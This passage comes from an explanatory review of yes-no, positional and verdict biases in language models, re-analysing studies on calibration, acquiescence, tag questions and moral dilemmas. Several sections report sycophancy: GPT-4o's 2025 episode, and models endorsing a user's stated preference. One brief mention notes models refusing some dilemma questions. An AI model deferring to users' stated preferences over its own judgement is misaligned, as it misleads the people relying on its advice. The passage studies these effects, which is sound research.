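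Bhatt and Ivanova compared all three corrections on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured bias as the share of answers a model would need to change to use every label equally often. For yes-no questions, this is half the absolute value of the bias defined earlier. The table gives the base model's accuracy, with the bias in brackets.

| Questions | Uncorrected | Meaningless input | Batch average | Balanced set |
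|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% (0.20) | 86.0% (0.02) | 86.3% (0.12) | 86.6% (0.01) |
| Reading | 59.0% (0.41) | 70.8% (0.29) | 85.5% (0.10) | 87.9% (0.01) |
| Properties | 79.0% (0.19) | 85.9% (0.09) | 87.5% (0.01) | 87.0% (0.01) |
| Situations | 65.9% (0.31) | 72.5% (0.03) | 71.9% (0.08) | 72.5% (0.02) |
| Entailment (first set) | 49.0% (0.33) | 60.7% (0.30) | 53.3% (0.19) | 54.4% (0.11) |
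| Science, four options | 52.1% (0.15) | 41.6% (0.52) | 52.4% (0.11) | 52.3% (0.04) |

Across all ten sets of questions and both the base and instruction-tuned versions, accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points with a meaningless input, 3.9 with batch averaging and 4.3 with the balanced set. Average bias was 0.17 without correction, 0.20 with a meaningless input, 0.09 with batch averaging and 0.05 with the balanced set. The balanced set therefore reduced bias clearly more than the other methods, but improved accuracy only slightly more than batch averaging.

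Making a model's answers more even does not always make them more accurate. On the first entailment set, the meaningless input improved accuracy the most but barely reduced the bias. On four-option questions, where the models had little bias to begin with, the balanced set made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Corrections rarely transfer

Reusing a correction would be more convenient than calculating a new one each time. Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction still worked after they changed the model, the prompt or the set of questions, one at a time. They counted a transfer as successful if the reused correction achieved at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain of a correction made for the new conditions.

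| Change | Transfers tried | Successful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different questions | 912 | 21.9% |
| Different model | 1,008 | 10.4% |
| Different prompt | 624 | 10.4% |

The 80% standard is strict, especially where the original gain was tiny, but the average results were poor too. Borrowed corrections slightly increased bias when the model or prompt changed. When only the questions changed, they reduced bias by just 0.02 and raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

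Zheng and colleagues had been more optimistic about their own correction, which estimates a model's preference for A, B, C or D by moving the options between letters. They found that estimates from one subject worked reasonably well on others. However, their questions all had the same format, with four lettered options, while Bhatt and Ivanova's yes-no questions ranged from sums to social situations. Zheng and colleagues also did not require a transferred correction to keep 80% of its original benefit.

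Both corrections also rely on first-token probabilities, which are not always available and may not match a model's written answer.

### Why the method does not work for opinions

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a set of them cannot be balanced to make "yes" correct half the time. If a model says yes to 80 of 100 proposals for new public services, it may favour either the word "yes" or public services. Subtracting its average log probabilities would push its answers towards an even split in either case, which could erase a real opinion.

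Batch averaging has the same problem. A correction based on factual questions would avoid it, but the transfer results suggest that such a correction would probably not suit opinion questions.

Another approach is to compare two answer formats. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models supported 74.5% of statements about values when they answered on a continuous scale, but only 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no and "yes" meant support. This suggests a lean towards "no", but only if the scale is neutral. A model might rate a statement mildly favourably and still not find it convincing enough for a "yes".

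Researchers can instead create the balance with flip pairs. If the two statements in each pair are exact opposites, "yes" matches the model's opinion exactly once per pair, so averaging over the pairs can reveal a preference for "yes" even when the researchers don't know the model's opinion.

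## "Do you agree?" and "..., right?": does inviting agreement produce it in models?

Factual questions can also show whether a model says yes more often when the wording invites it to. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun put the same questions to five models in five phrasings, some of which asked whether the model agreed. Braun expected the models to say yes too often, as people do. Braun concluded instead that in English they prefer the word "no", whatever "no" means in answer to the question, but the published counts point to a different conclusion.

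### Five ways of asking about a clause

The questions came from nine classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. All the texts were legal, but some tasks required little knowledge of law, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. For a contract clause, the five phrasings would be:

- Neutral: What kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"?
- Plain: Is this clause valid?
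- Agreement: Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Negated agreement: Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Disagreement: Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In every version except the neutral one, the models had to answer "Yes" or "No". "Yes" meant "valid" in the plain and agreement questions, but "void" in the disagreement question.

The table shows how the models answered 3,394 English questions. The "neutral" column gives the share of answers that were the first option, and the other columns give the share that were "yes". The last row shows what these shares would be if a model answered every question correctly.

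| Model | Neutral | Plain | Agree | Don't you agree | Disagree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 57% |
| All correct | 49% | 49% | 49% | unclear | 51% |

Braun compared how often each model answered "no" with how often it chose the second option in the neutral version. For the plain question, "no" was between 31% and 203% more common. For the disagreement question, it was more common in four of the five models. Since "no" means opposite things in these two questions, Braun inferred that the models had a bias toward the word itself.

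For the disagreement question, Braun compares "no" answers with the wrong option in the neutral version. A model that says no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is choosing "valid", which is the first option in the neutral version. Llama 3.1 8B said no to the disagreement questions 1,390 times and chose the second neutral option 479 times, which Braun reports as an increase of 190%. But it chose the first neutral option 2,915 times, so the correct figure is a decrease of 52%.

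### Recounting the answers as a flip pair

The agreement and disagreement questions form a flip pair. If a model says yes to one exactly when it says no to the other, its two "yes" shares will add up to 1. A total above 1 means a pull towards "yes", and a total below 1 means a pull towards "no". Braun did not calculate these totals, but they follow from the published counts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the total is (2,279 + 2,004) / 3,394 = 1.26.

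| Model | Total of "yes" shares | Correct, agree | Correct, disagree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.26 | 74% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.20 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.28 | 72% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.30 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 82% | 72% |

Four of the five models therefore lean towards "yes" on this pair, and GPT-4o barely leans either way. In Polish, all five models have totals above 1, from 1.07 to 1.62. In German, two models lean towards "yes", two lean towards "no", and GPT-4o's total is 1.00.

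The accuracy figures in the table are also recalculated, because Braun's appendix scores "yes" as the first option even in the disagreement question, which marks right answers as wrong. After this correction, three of the models still did no better than chance on the disagreement question, though they did well on the agreement question.

Llama 3.3 70B said yes to 38% of the agreement questions and 92% of the disagreement questions. If these models had simply overlooked the "dis" in "disagree", they would have given the same answers to both. Llama said yes to the disagreement question 89% of the time when that was correct and 95% of the time when it was wrong, so the text made little difference to its answer. GPT-4o handled the disagreement question best and showed no lean towards "yes". The lean may therefore appear mainly when a model cannot work out what a question means, much as Fritz's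 students marked "true" when they had to guess.

Much of the apparent lean towards "no" in the plain and agreement questions comes from comparing them with the neutral version. In that version, the first option was correct about half the time, but the models chose it 52% to 88% of the time. One task asked whether a clause specified "Cap" or "Uncapped" for liability. Half the clauses did not belong in the "cap" category, yet four of the five models answered "Cap" at least 94% of the time. They may have favoured the first option, or "Uncapped" may have seemed wrong for a clause that was not about liability.

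Judged against the correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma answered yes to the plain question too often. The other three models answered no too often, by 11 to 13 points. But those three also answered yes too often to the disagreement question, and both errors amount to choosing the second option. They may have been biased against classifying a sentence as a definition or finding that a clause imposed a restriction, rather than biased toward the word "no".

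### Does the invitation itself matter?

The plain, agreement and negated questions are easier to compare with one another, because all three offer "Yes" and "No" in the same order and "yes" usually has the same meaning. In English, all five models answered "yes" more often to "Do you agree?" than to the plain question, by 1 to 8 points, and more often still to "Don't you agree?", by another 4 to 8 points. This is the effect Braun was looking for, though it is small. It was less consistent in the other languages. Three of the five models in German and four in Polish answered "yes" more often to "Do you agree?" than to the plain question.

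The result for "Don't you agree?" is harder to interpret because of the ambiguity Braun pointed out. An English speaker who does not agree may reply "Yes, I don't" or "No, I don't", and in Japanese the usual word for "yes" can confirm the negative. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, had eight models begin their replies with "yes" or "no" and then give a full sentence. A fixed rule treated "yes" as affirming the term named in the question, and another model classified the meaning of the full sentence. Across six languages, the two readings conflicted in 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones. Some of the extra "yes" answers to "Don't you agree?" may therefore not express agreement.

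Braun's experiment also can't separate the effect of the word "yes" from the effect of its position, because the instructions always listed "Yes" before "No". Either yes-saying or a preference for the first option would push the flip-pair totals above 1. Each phrasing had only one version per task, and every text came from the legal domain, as Braun acknowledges. The counts undermine the claim that these models prefer "no" regardless of what it means, but they do not establish a general preference for "yes".

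### Saying "no" instead of "I don't know"

Other experiments give better evidence of a lean towards "no". *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) turned complex reasoning problems into yes-no questions and found that models gave too many negative answers. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, then investigated whether models favour the word "no" itself or the negative judgement it expresses.

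The researchers tested four models on seven sets of questions. For each model, they first sorted the questions into those it answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those it said it could not answer. They then asked each question in two formats, one requiring "Yes" or "No" and the other offering two options that expressed the same verdicts in more specific words.

In 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, models that lacked the relevant knowledge leaned further towards the negative answer in the yes-no format than in the other format. A respondent who knows nothing about a subject might reasonably guess that a specific claim is false, but that should have affected both formats equally. The difference suggests that the word "no" mattered as well.

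Song and colleagues also let the models reply that a question was unanswerable. The models switched to this option more often from "no" than from "yes". On yes-no questions that Qwen 2.5 7B lacked the knowledge to answer, it switched 94% of its "no" answers, compared with 30% to 46% of its "yes" answers. Many of its "no" answers had apparently meant "I don't know". Supplying a relevant text also reduced the models' lean towards "no", while asking them to reason step by step usually increased it.

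A third format kept the words but presented them as lettered options, "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". This reduced the lean in most cases for every model except Mistral. Song and colleagues attribute this to the models no longer having to write "No". But in the example they give, "Yes" was both first and labelled A, so a preference for that letter or position would also have reduced the lean.

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* separated the effect of the answer word from that of the judgement more directly. Models classified texts as positive or negative. In one version "yes" meant positive, in another "no" meant positive, and in a third the models answered with the letters K and L. The models leaned towards negative judgements overall, and also towards the word "no". Huang and colleagues also found a lean towards "no" on plain moral questions, in all eight of their models and all six languages.

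However, the direction varies between models. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models pairs of opposite questions about texts, such as whether a reply was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. All four Llama models had positive scores for agreement, between 0.2 and 2.4 points, while all four OpenAI models had negative scores, between −0.6 and −1.4. Hwang and colleagues say they centred the scores on the mean, but the published scores do not average to zero, so a negative score may not mean that a model answered "no" more often than "yes". Contradictions were a bigger problem than leaning in one direction. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 6% of the pairs and the smallest Llama model on 66%.

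### "Right?" and "maybe?"

None of these experiments states a user's own preference, but people often ask a chatbot to confirm a choice they have already made. In Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, 106 models answered questions about 20 everyday decisions, such as naming a cat, accepting a job offer or choosing between renting and buying. A user deciding on a cat's name might ask:

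- Is Luna the better choice?
- Luna is the better choice, right?
- Luna is the better choice, maybe?

The models had to reply with only "Yes" or "No". Parikh asked about both options, so each model also had to say whether Willow was the better name. Averaging the answers over the two names cancels a model's preference for one of them. Comparing this average with the average for the plain question also cancels any tendency to say yes that is equally strong in both versions of the question.

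Ending a question with "right?" lowered models' agreement by an average of 7 points compared with the plain question. It significantly reduced agreement in 35 models and increased it in eight. "Maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than "right?" overall, and more agreement in 103 of the 106 models. If models simply told users what they wanted to hear, "right?" should have increased agreement, because Parikh cites research in which sycophancy increased as users moved from asking a question to stating a view and then to expressing a conviction.

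Another test had the user state a preference before asking the plain question: "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" This increased agreement by 24 points on average, and increased it in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the plain question, GPT-5.6 Luna (the shared name is a coincidence) agreed 28 points less often when the user said "right?" but 48 points more often when the user had settled on the option.

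Parikh concludes that the models that resisted "right?" were reacting to the form of the request. They were not reacting to that one word, because "correct?" had a very similar effect, with a correlation of 0.89 across the models. They were also not resisting users' preferences in general, because they accepted a stated preference.

Adding "right?" to a question tended to produce less agreement in newer models than in older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with the tag than with the plain question, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Among Anthropic's models, the effect went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across six families of models, release order correlated at −0.50 with the tag's effect, though the DeepSeek models never became resistant to it.

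Companies may have trained recent models to resist questions that invite agreement. OpenAI documented a change in training after GPT-4o became noticeably sycophantic in April 2025. But newer models also tend to be more capable, so release dates alone can't show whether such training or greater capability changed how models respond.

### Changing the plain question changes the result

Parikh repeated the experiment with two other plain questions. One named both options first ("Luna or Willow. Is Luna the better choice?"), and the other was "Should I go with Luna?" The table shows how often the models answered yes.

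| Plain question | Plain | "Right?" | "Maybe?" | Effect of "right?" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% | −7 points |
| The same, naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% | −1 point |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% | −17 points |

With the third question, "right?" significantly lowered agreement in 81 models and raised it in none, so a researcher who used only that question would conclude that nearly all models agree less often when asked "right?". When both options were named, it lowered agreement in 14 models and raised it in 12.

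Most of this difference comes from how often the models say yes to the plain question. When a change of wording raised that rate by 10 points, agreement with "right?" rose by only about 6, so the measured effect of the tag became about 4 points more negative. A low rate of agreement with the plain question can also hide a model's resistance to the tag. Adding "right?" lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement from 24% to 4% on the first question and from 59% to 8% on the third. But when the question named both options, the model said yes 2% of the time without a tag, so "right?" could hardly lower the rate further.

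The "yes" answers to the plain questions don't simply measure yes-saying either. If a model always preferred one name to the other, its "yes" shares for Luna and Willow would add up to 1. Doubling the averages in the table gives totals of 0.96, 0.62 and 1.42 for the three plain questions. But the questions about Luna and Willow, like "approve" and "oppose", are not always exact opposites. A model that considers the names equally good could sincerely say that neither is better and still recommend going with either one.

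The trend across releases also depends on the wording. Its correlation of −0.50 weakened to −0.32 when the question named both options, and to −0.13 after Parikh excluded models that almost never said yes to the plain question. For "Should I go with Luna?", the correlation was −0.11, and both old and new models tended to resist "right?".

The gap between "maybe?" and "right?", which was 27, 30 and 21 points in the three versions, is more reliable because it does not depend on the plain question. Part of it probably comes from the meaning of "maybe", since a model can agree both that Luna might be the better choice and that Willow might be, without contradicting itself. This explanation fits "I should go with Luna, maybe?" less well, and the gap was smallest there. In that version "maybe?" raised agreement by only 4 points, so most of the gap came from "right?" lowering it.

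### Letters instead of "yes" and "no"

Parikh tested whether models prefer the word "yes" by having 102 of them answer the first plain question and its "right?" version with A or B. Each letter meant "yes" half the time.

The extra agreement that some models had shown after "right?" largely disappeared. It fell from 32 points to 4 for MythoMax, an older open model, from 24 to 6 for Phi-4, and from 16 to zero for Qwen 2.5 72B. A constant preference for "yes" can't explain the original figures, since it would have raised agreement with the plain question just as much. These models seem to have had a tendency to write "yes" that grew stronger when the user made a statement and asked for confirmation.

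Of 49 models that had clearly agreed less after "right?", 48 still agreed less when they answered with letters. The average effect of the tag went from −7 to −11 points, mostly because the models that had agreed more no longer did. Parikh reports the letter results only for "right?", so we can't tell whether "maybe?" or a stated preference also makes models more inclined to write "yes".

### What training adds

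Parikh also tested four open models whose developers had released versions from different points in training. Developers typically train a base model on examples of good replies, and later reward replies that people or automatic checks rate higher. The table compares each base model with its final version. The first two effects are percentage-point differences from the plain question.

| Model | "Right?", base | Final | Stated preference, base | Final | "Maybe?" minus "right?", base | Final |
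|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +9 | +16 | +19 | +36 | −3 | +13 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1 | +9 | −1 | +18 | +5 | +10 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +3 | +4 | +2 | +24 | −4 | +22 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | −1 | +9 | +17 | +31 | 0 | +28 |

None of the base models clearly distinguished "maybe?" from "right?", but all the final versions did. Later training also made every model more likely to endorse a stated preference. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the largest increase came when the developers trained it to favour the better of two replies, which raised the effect of a stated preference from 19 points to 42. But a stated preference already had a large effect on two of the base models, so some of this tendency can come from learning to continue ordinary text.

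No version of the four models clearly resisted "right?". The recent commercial models that do resist it may have had training that these open models lacked, but it is not clear from this comparison what that training was.

### Yes-saying or deference to the user?

People may agree with an interviewer out of politeness, in which case acquiescence and deference are hard to tell apart. The two are easier to separate in models, because a researcher can remove the user's opinion from the prompt or replace the word "yes".

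The tendency to answer "yes" in Braun's flip pair looks more like yes-saying than sycophancy. "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" does not reveal what the user thinks, yet Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to it almost regardless of the clause. The extra agreement with "right?" in older models also looks mostly like yes-saying. Most of it disappeared when the models answered with letters, even though the user's preference was just as clear.

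The effect of a stated preference is the best evidence of deference, because the question stayed the same and only the sentence before it told the model what the user wanted. But agreeing is not always sycophantic here. Someone's preference for Luna is a good reason to think that Luna is the better name for their cat, while a preference for buying a house is a weaker reason to think that they should buy rather than rent. Comparing these two kinds of decision would help separate deference from a sensible use of the information. Parikh reports such a comparison only for "right?", where the effects on matters of taste and on more consequential choices did not differ significantly.

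The same models that resisted "right?" endorsed stated preferences, so their resistance does not show that they are independent of their users. It may not show disagreement either. Someone who read a sample of the models' longer replies judged that 24 of the 47 that began with "no" were refusals or meant "it depends". Parikh therefore measured only how often models agreed and did not treat the remaining answers as disagreement.

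A clearer test would be to ask about the option the user has rejected: "I've settled on Luna. Is Willow the better choice?" Deference would make "no" more likely, while yes-saying would still make "yes" more likely. Suppose a model says yes to 48% of plain questions and to 72% of questions about the option the user has chosen. If it says yes to only 24% of questions about the rejected option, it is following the user's preference. If it says yes to 72% of those as well, any stated preference makes it more likely to say yes. Parikh's questions were always about the option the user had chosen, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

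## Moral questions asked in both directions: separating the judgement from the answer

A moral dilemma offers two courses of action, and a researcher can ask about either. Suppose a nurse has promised to keep a patient's diagnosis secret, but the patient's partner is at risk of infection. The question could be "Should the nurse warn the partner?" or "Should the nurse keep the promise?" Someone who favours a warning will say yes to the first question and no to the second. Someone with omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, will say no to the first and yes to the second. A respondent who says no to both is not expressing a consistent view about what the nurse should do.

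Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used rewordings of this kind to compare language models with people. In their first study, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, the models favoured inaction more than people did. In a follow-up with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards "no", so their decision or advice flipped when the question changed direction. People showed no such lean. The results were similar when 491 people and the models were given everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to 404 Media, the research covered four models. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o was the exception to the lean towards "no".

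Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and concluded that it was the likely source of both biases. Other preferences do not follow this pattern. In the census study, base models favoured "A" about as strongly as instruction-tuned ones, and Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-tuned models usually had a weaker yes-no bias.

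A lean towards "no" could have several causes. In a question that ends "yes or no", the word "no" comes last, and it also expresses a negative verdict. Rewording the question can show that the lean exists, but not which of these causes is responsible.

### Splitting word from position

Huang set out to separate the causes using 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The dilemmas include sacrificing someone to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping it. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, most of them at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million requests. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about vets, so the main results cover the other 18.

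The basic questions were "Do you approve…?" and "Do you oppose…?", identical except for the verb. Huang asked both with "yes" listed first and again with "no" listed first. In the first order, a preference for the word "yes" and a preference for the first option push the same way. In the second order they push in opposite ways:

pull with "yes" first = word + position

pull with "no" first = word − position

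For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull was −0.908 with "yes" first. Huang's published components imply a pull of −0.484 with "no" first. Averaging the two gives the word pull, and halving their difference gives the position pull:

word = (−0.908 − 0.484) / 2 = −0.696

position = (−0.908 + 0.484) / 2 = −0.212

The minus signs mean that the model favoured the word "no" and the option listed last. Averaged over "approve" and "oppose", it said no about 95% of the time when "no" came last and 74% of the time when "no" came first. A researcher who used only the usual order, with "no" last, would have attributed the whole shift towards "no" to the word itself, although nearly a quarter of it came from position.

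The estimate for this model is less reliable than its three decimal places suggest, because only 43% of Huang's planned comparisons were complete. A complete comparison needs a readable answer to all four versions of a question.

"Approve" and "oppose" also share a weakness with many flip pairs, because a model that is neutral about a course of action could sincerely say no to both. Huang gives several reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the word pull. When models could answer in their own words, they nearly always chose a side. Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4 mini on 17, yet their word pulls were −0.70 and +0.01. If indecision produced the "no" answers, both models should have given them.

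### Letters in place of "yes" and "no"

In these questions, the word "no" still always goes with the negative verdict. Huang separated the two by having the models answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes or "B" for no. Half the versions swapped the meanings of the letters, and half listed the negative answer first. Combined with the "approve" and "oppose" wordings, this gave eight versions of each question.

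A model that always chose "A", or always took the first option, would give the affirmative verdict in four of the eight versions. So would a model that answered purely by its opinion, because it would affirm either all four "approve" versions or all four "oppose" versions. Only an attraction to the affirmative verdict itself would raise the total above half. Verdict attachment is the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones.

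The table gives results for the eight models Huang tested without reasoning. A negative figure in the last two columns means the model favoured "B" or "2".

| Model | Pull, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict (letters) | "A" over "B" | "1" over "2" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.40 | −0.23 |
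| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.12 | −0.19 |

Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no", but it did not lean towards the negative verdict when letters replaced the words. This is further evidence against neutrality, because a neutral model would have kept choosing whichever letter meant no.

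GPT-5.6 Luna shows the reverse pattern. With letters as labels, it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, but its pull in the ordinary test was too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher using only the ordinary test would have judged it one of the least biased models. Huang repeated the letter test with four other pairs of labels and at three levels of reasoning, and found verdict attachment in all 15 combinations, from +0.16 to +0.42.

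The ordinary test should have detected this too, since "yes" is the affirmative verdict and a model attached to that verdict should say it too often. Perhaps a bias against the word "yes" cancelled out the attachment, or perhaps the attachment arises only when a model has to translate its verdict into a code. One of Huang's label pairs gives some support to the second explanation. The labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, with their meanings swapped in half the versions, as with the letters. Luna's verdict attachment was +0.36 with these labels, while its pull towards either word was only 0.02.

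The attachment also depends on the verbs in the questions. Huang repeated the experiment on three models with questions closer to those of Cheung and colleagues, which ask about one course of action and then about the other. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and a word pull of −0.29 appeared. This might be because a person can approve of the lives that a sacrifice saves and still oppose the sacrifice, whereas the two courses of action exclude each other. In any case, +0.42 describes only how Luna answers "approve" and "oppose" questions in code. The recast questions strengthened the word pull in the two Claude models, from −0.70 to −0.85 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.40 to −0.58 in Haiku 4.5.

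### No general liking for "A" or "1"

Because Huang swapped the meanings of the labels, the results can also show whether models favour "1", as Bhatt and Ivanova's models seemed to. Instead, the estimates favoured "2" in 17 of the 23 configurations, and the largest preference for "1" was only 0.06. With letters, 21 of the 23 favoured "B", the opposite of the preference in the census study. Most of these preferences were small, with only five in each set larger than 0.1.

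A model's preference for one label is also weak evidence of how it will treat other labels. Opus 5 had a pull of 0.32 towards "B" but almost none towards "1" or "2". Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" alone changed models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier claims about how closely models' moral judgements match people's could not be upheld, because the way the options were presented had influenced the results.

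### How close is this to human yes-saying?

Verdict attachment resembles human acquiescence more than Huang's other components do. People acquiesce whether the word is "yes", "true" or "agree", and Luna's attachment likewise persisted when the labels changed. It was also large by human standards, as people's average pull was 0.10 in Krosnick's ten studies and about 0.17 in Hill and Roberts's experiments.

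But people show acquiescence in ordinary yes-no questions, where Luna showed none. Four of the eight models in the table leaned clearly towards "no" in that format, and the people who answered dilemmas for Cheung and colleagues did not lean either way. Huang's requests included no user's opinion, so deference to the user can't explain the attachment either.

If models affirm to save effort, as satisficing theory predicts people do, reasoning should reduce their verdict attachment. In Luna it fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 with low reasoning and +0.22 with high, but in GPT-5.4 mini it rose from +0.22 without reasoning to +0.32 with low, then fell to +0.12 with high. On this evidence, a few models show a tendency in some formats that resembles acquiescence, but most of the bias in the panel is of another kind.

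### Why the pull is strongest near a tie

The average pull also depends on which dilemmas a researcher chooses. To show why, Huang measured each model's view without a yes-no question. The models rated how acceptable it was to keep the rule and to break it, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, in 24 versions that varied the wording and the direction of the scale. Huang rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the rating for keeping the rule from the rating for breaking it. The result, θ, runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning that the two ratings were equal.

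Huang then fitted a curve to the yes-no answers:

p+ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p- = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here p+ and p- are the shares of answers in favour of breaking the rule, as in any flip pair. The logistic function σ converts a number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The form of the question shifts the model by m, and s is how gradually the model's answers change as its view changes. If s is small, the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other.

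Suppose m is −0.3 and s is 0.3. On a dilemma where θ is 0, p+ is σ(−1) = 0.27 and p- is σ(1) = 0.73, a pull of −0.46. On a dilemma where θ is 0.9, p+ is σ(2) = 0.88 and p- is σ(4) = 0.98, a pull of only −0.10. The form of the question shifts the model equally in both cases, but on the second dilemma the model leans so strongly one way that the shift changes few answers. Cronbach noticed something similar in students, who defaulted to "true" only when unsure.

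A set of easy moral questions would therefore make almost any model look unbiased. Even with real dilemmas, a small pull can have different explanations. GPT-5.4 mini was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little pull, so it is probably hard to sway. Gemini 3 Flash's average pull was also close to zero, but it was near a tie on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggest a substantial shift towards "no" that its firm views mostly hid. Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting was so decisive that Huang could not tell how easily the wording would sway it.

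### What reasoning removed and what it left

Reasoning usually weakened the large pulls. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's pull in the ordinary test shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42. Opus 5's went from −0.32 to −0.04 at maximum reasoning.

Reasoning reduced some components but left others unchanged or larger. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02, but the word pull barely changed, from −0.15 to −0.16. Luna's verdict attachment halved, but the ordinary test would not have shown this, because the pull it measured stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting. In GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning raised the pull towards "yes" from 0.01 to 0.19.

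A model asked to reason may not do so. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its replies and Sonnet 5 in 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. A researcher who reports only the setting could easily conclude that reasoning has no effect, even though the models did hardly any.

Even so, response effects were common. Every configuration had at least one component that differed significantly from zero. With a stricter correction for the number of tests, and counting only effects larger than 0.05, 20 of the 23 configurations still had one.

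### Moral questions in six languages

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues published a comparison of eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French, based on 1.1 million replies. The 105 short stories (45 in Korean and French) described acts ranging from acceptable to clearly wrong. The models answered oppositely worded questions about each act, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?"

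On plain questions, the models leaned towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, with an average bias of −0.11. Huang and colleagues halve the difference between the two wordings, so this corresponds to a response pull of −0.22. The models therefore said no about 61% of the time when an unbiased respondent would have said it half the time. Qwen had the largest bias, at −0.19, and the two GPT-6 models the smallest, at −0.05.

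In another format, the models chose between two lettered sentences, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". They chose the second sentence about 55% of the time, a bias of +0.05 on the same halved scale. They also tended to choose the sentence containing the term used in the question, with an average bias of +0.08. For example, they were more likely to choose "I oppose" when asked whether they opposed the act. This is a mild form of yes-saying, but the same models leaned towards "no" when they had to answer "yes" or "no", a reversal also seen with Luna.

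The models' judgements were detectable despite these habits. Across stories, the scores from yes-no answers, lettered sentences and free replies typically correlated above 0.9. A model's scores also resembled its own scores in another language (0.88) more than they resembled another model's in the same language (0.81).

### What "yes" means after a negative question

After negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", the answer's opening "yes" or "no", interpreted by a fixed rule, conflicted with the rest of the sentence 31% of the time, compared with 3% after plain questions. Three stronger model configurations rechecked a sample of the conflicts. They agreed with the original reading of the sentence in at least 93% of the conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of those after plain questions, so the true conflict rate for plain questions may be nearer 2%.

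Speakers of different languages answer negative questions differently. Linguists usually describe English as polarity-based, meaning that "yes" affirms the positive statement, so "yes" in reply to "Wasn't it wrong?" means that it was wrong. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") usually confirms the negative. After "Do you not oppose it?", *hai* means "That's right, I don't oppose it." German has a separate word, *doch*, for contradicting a negative, so *doch* in reply to the same question means "I do oppose it." French uses *si* in the same way.

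The models did not always follow these descriptions. The table shows how often their opening word fitted the polarity-based pattern, averaged over the eight models. *Doch* and *si* count as "yes".

| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not agree?" |
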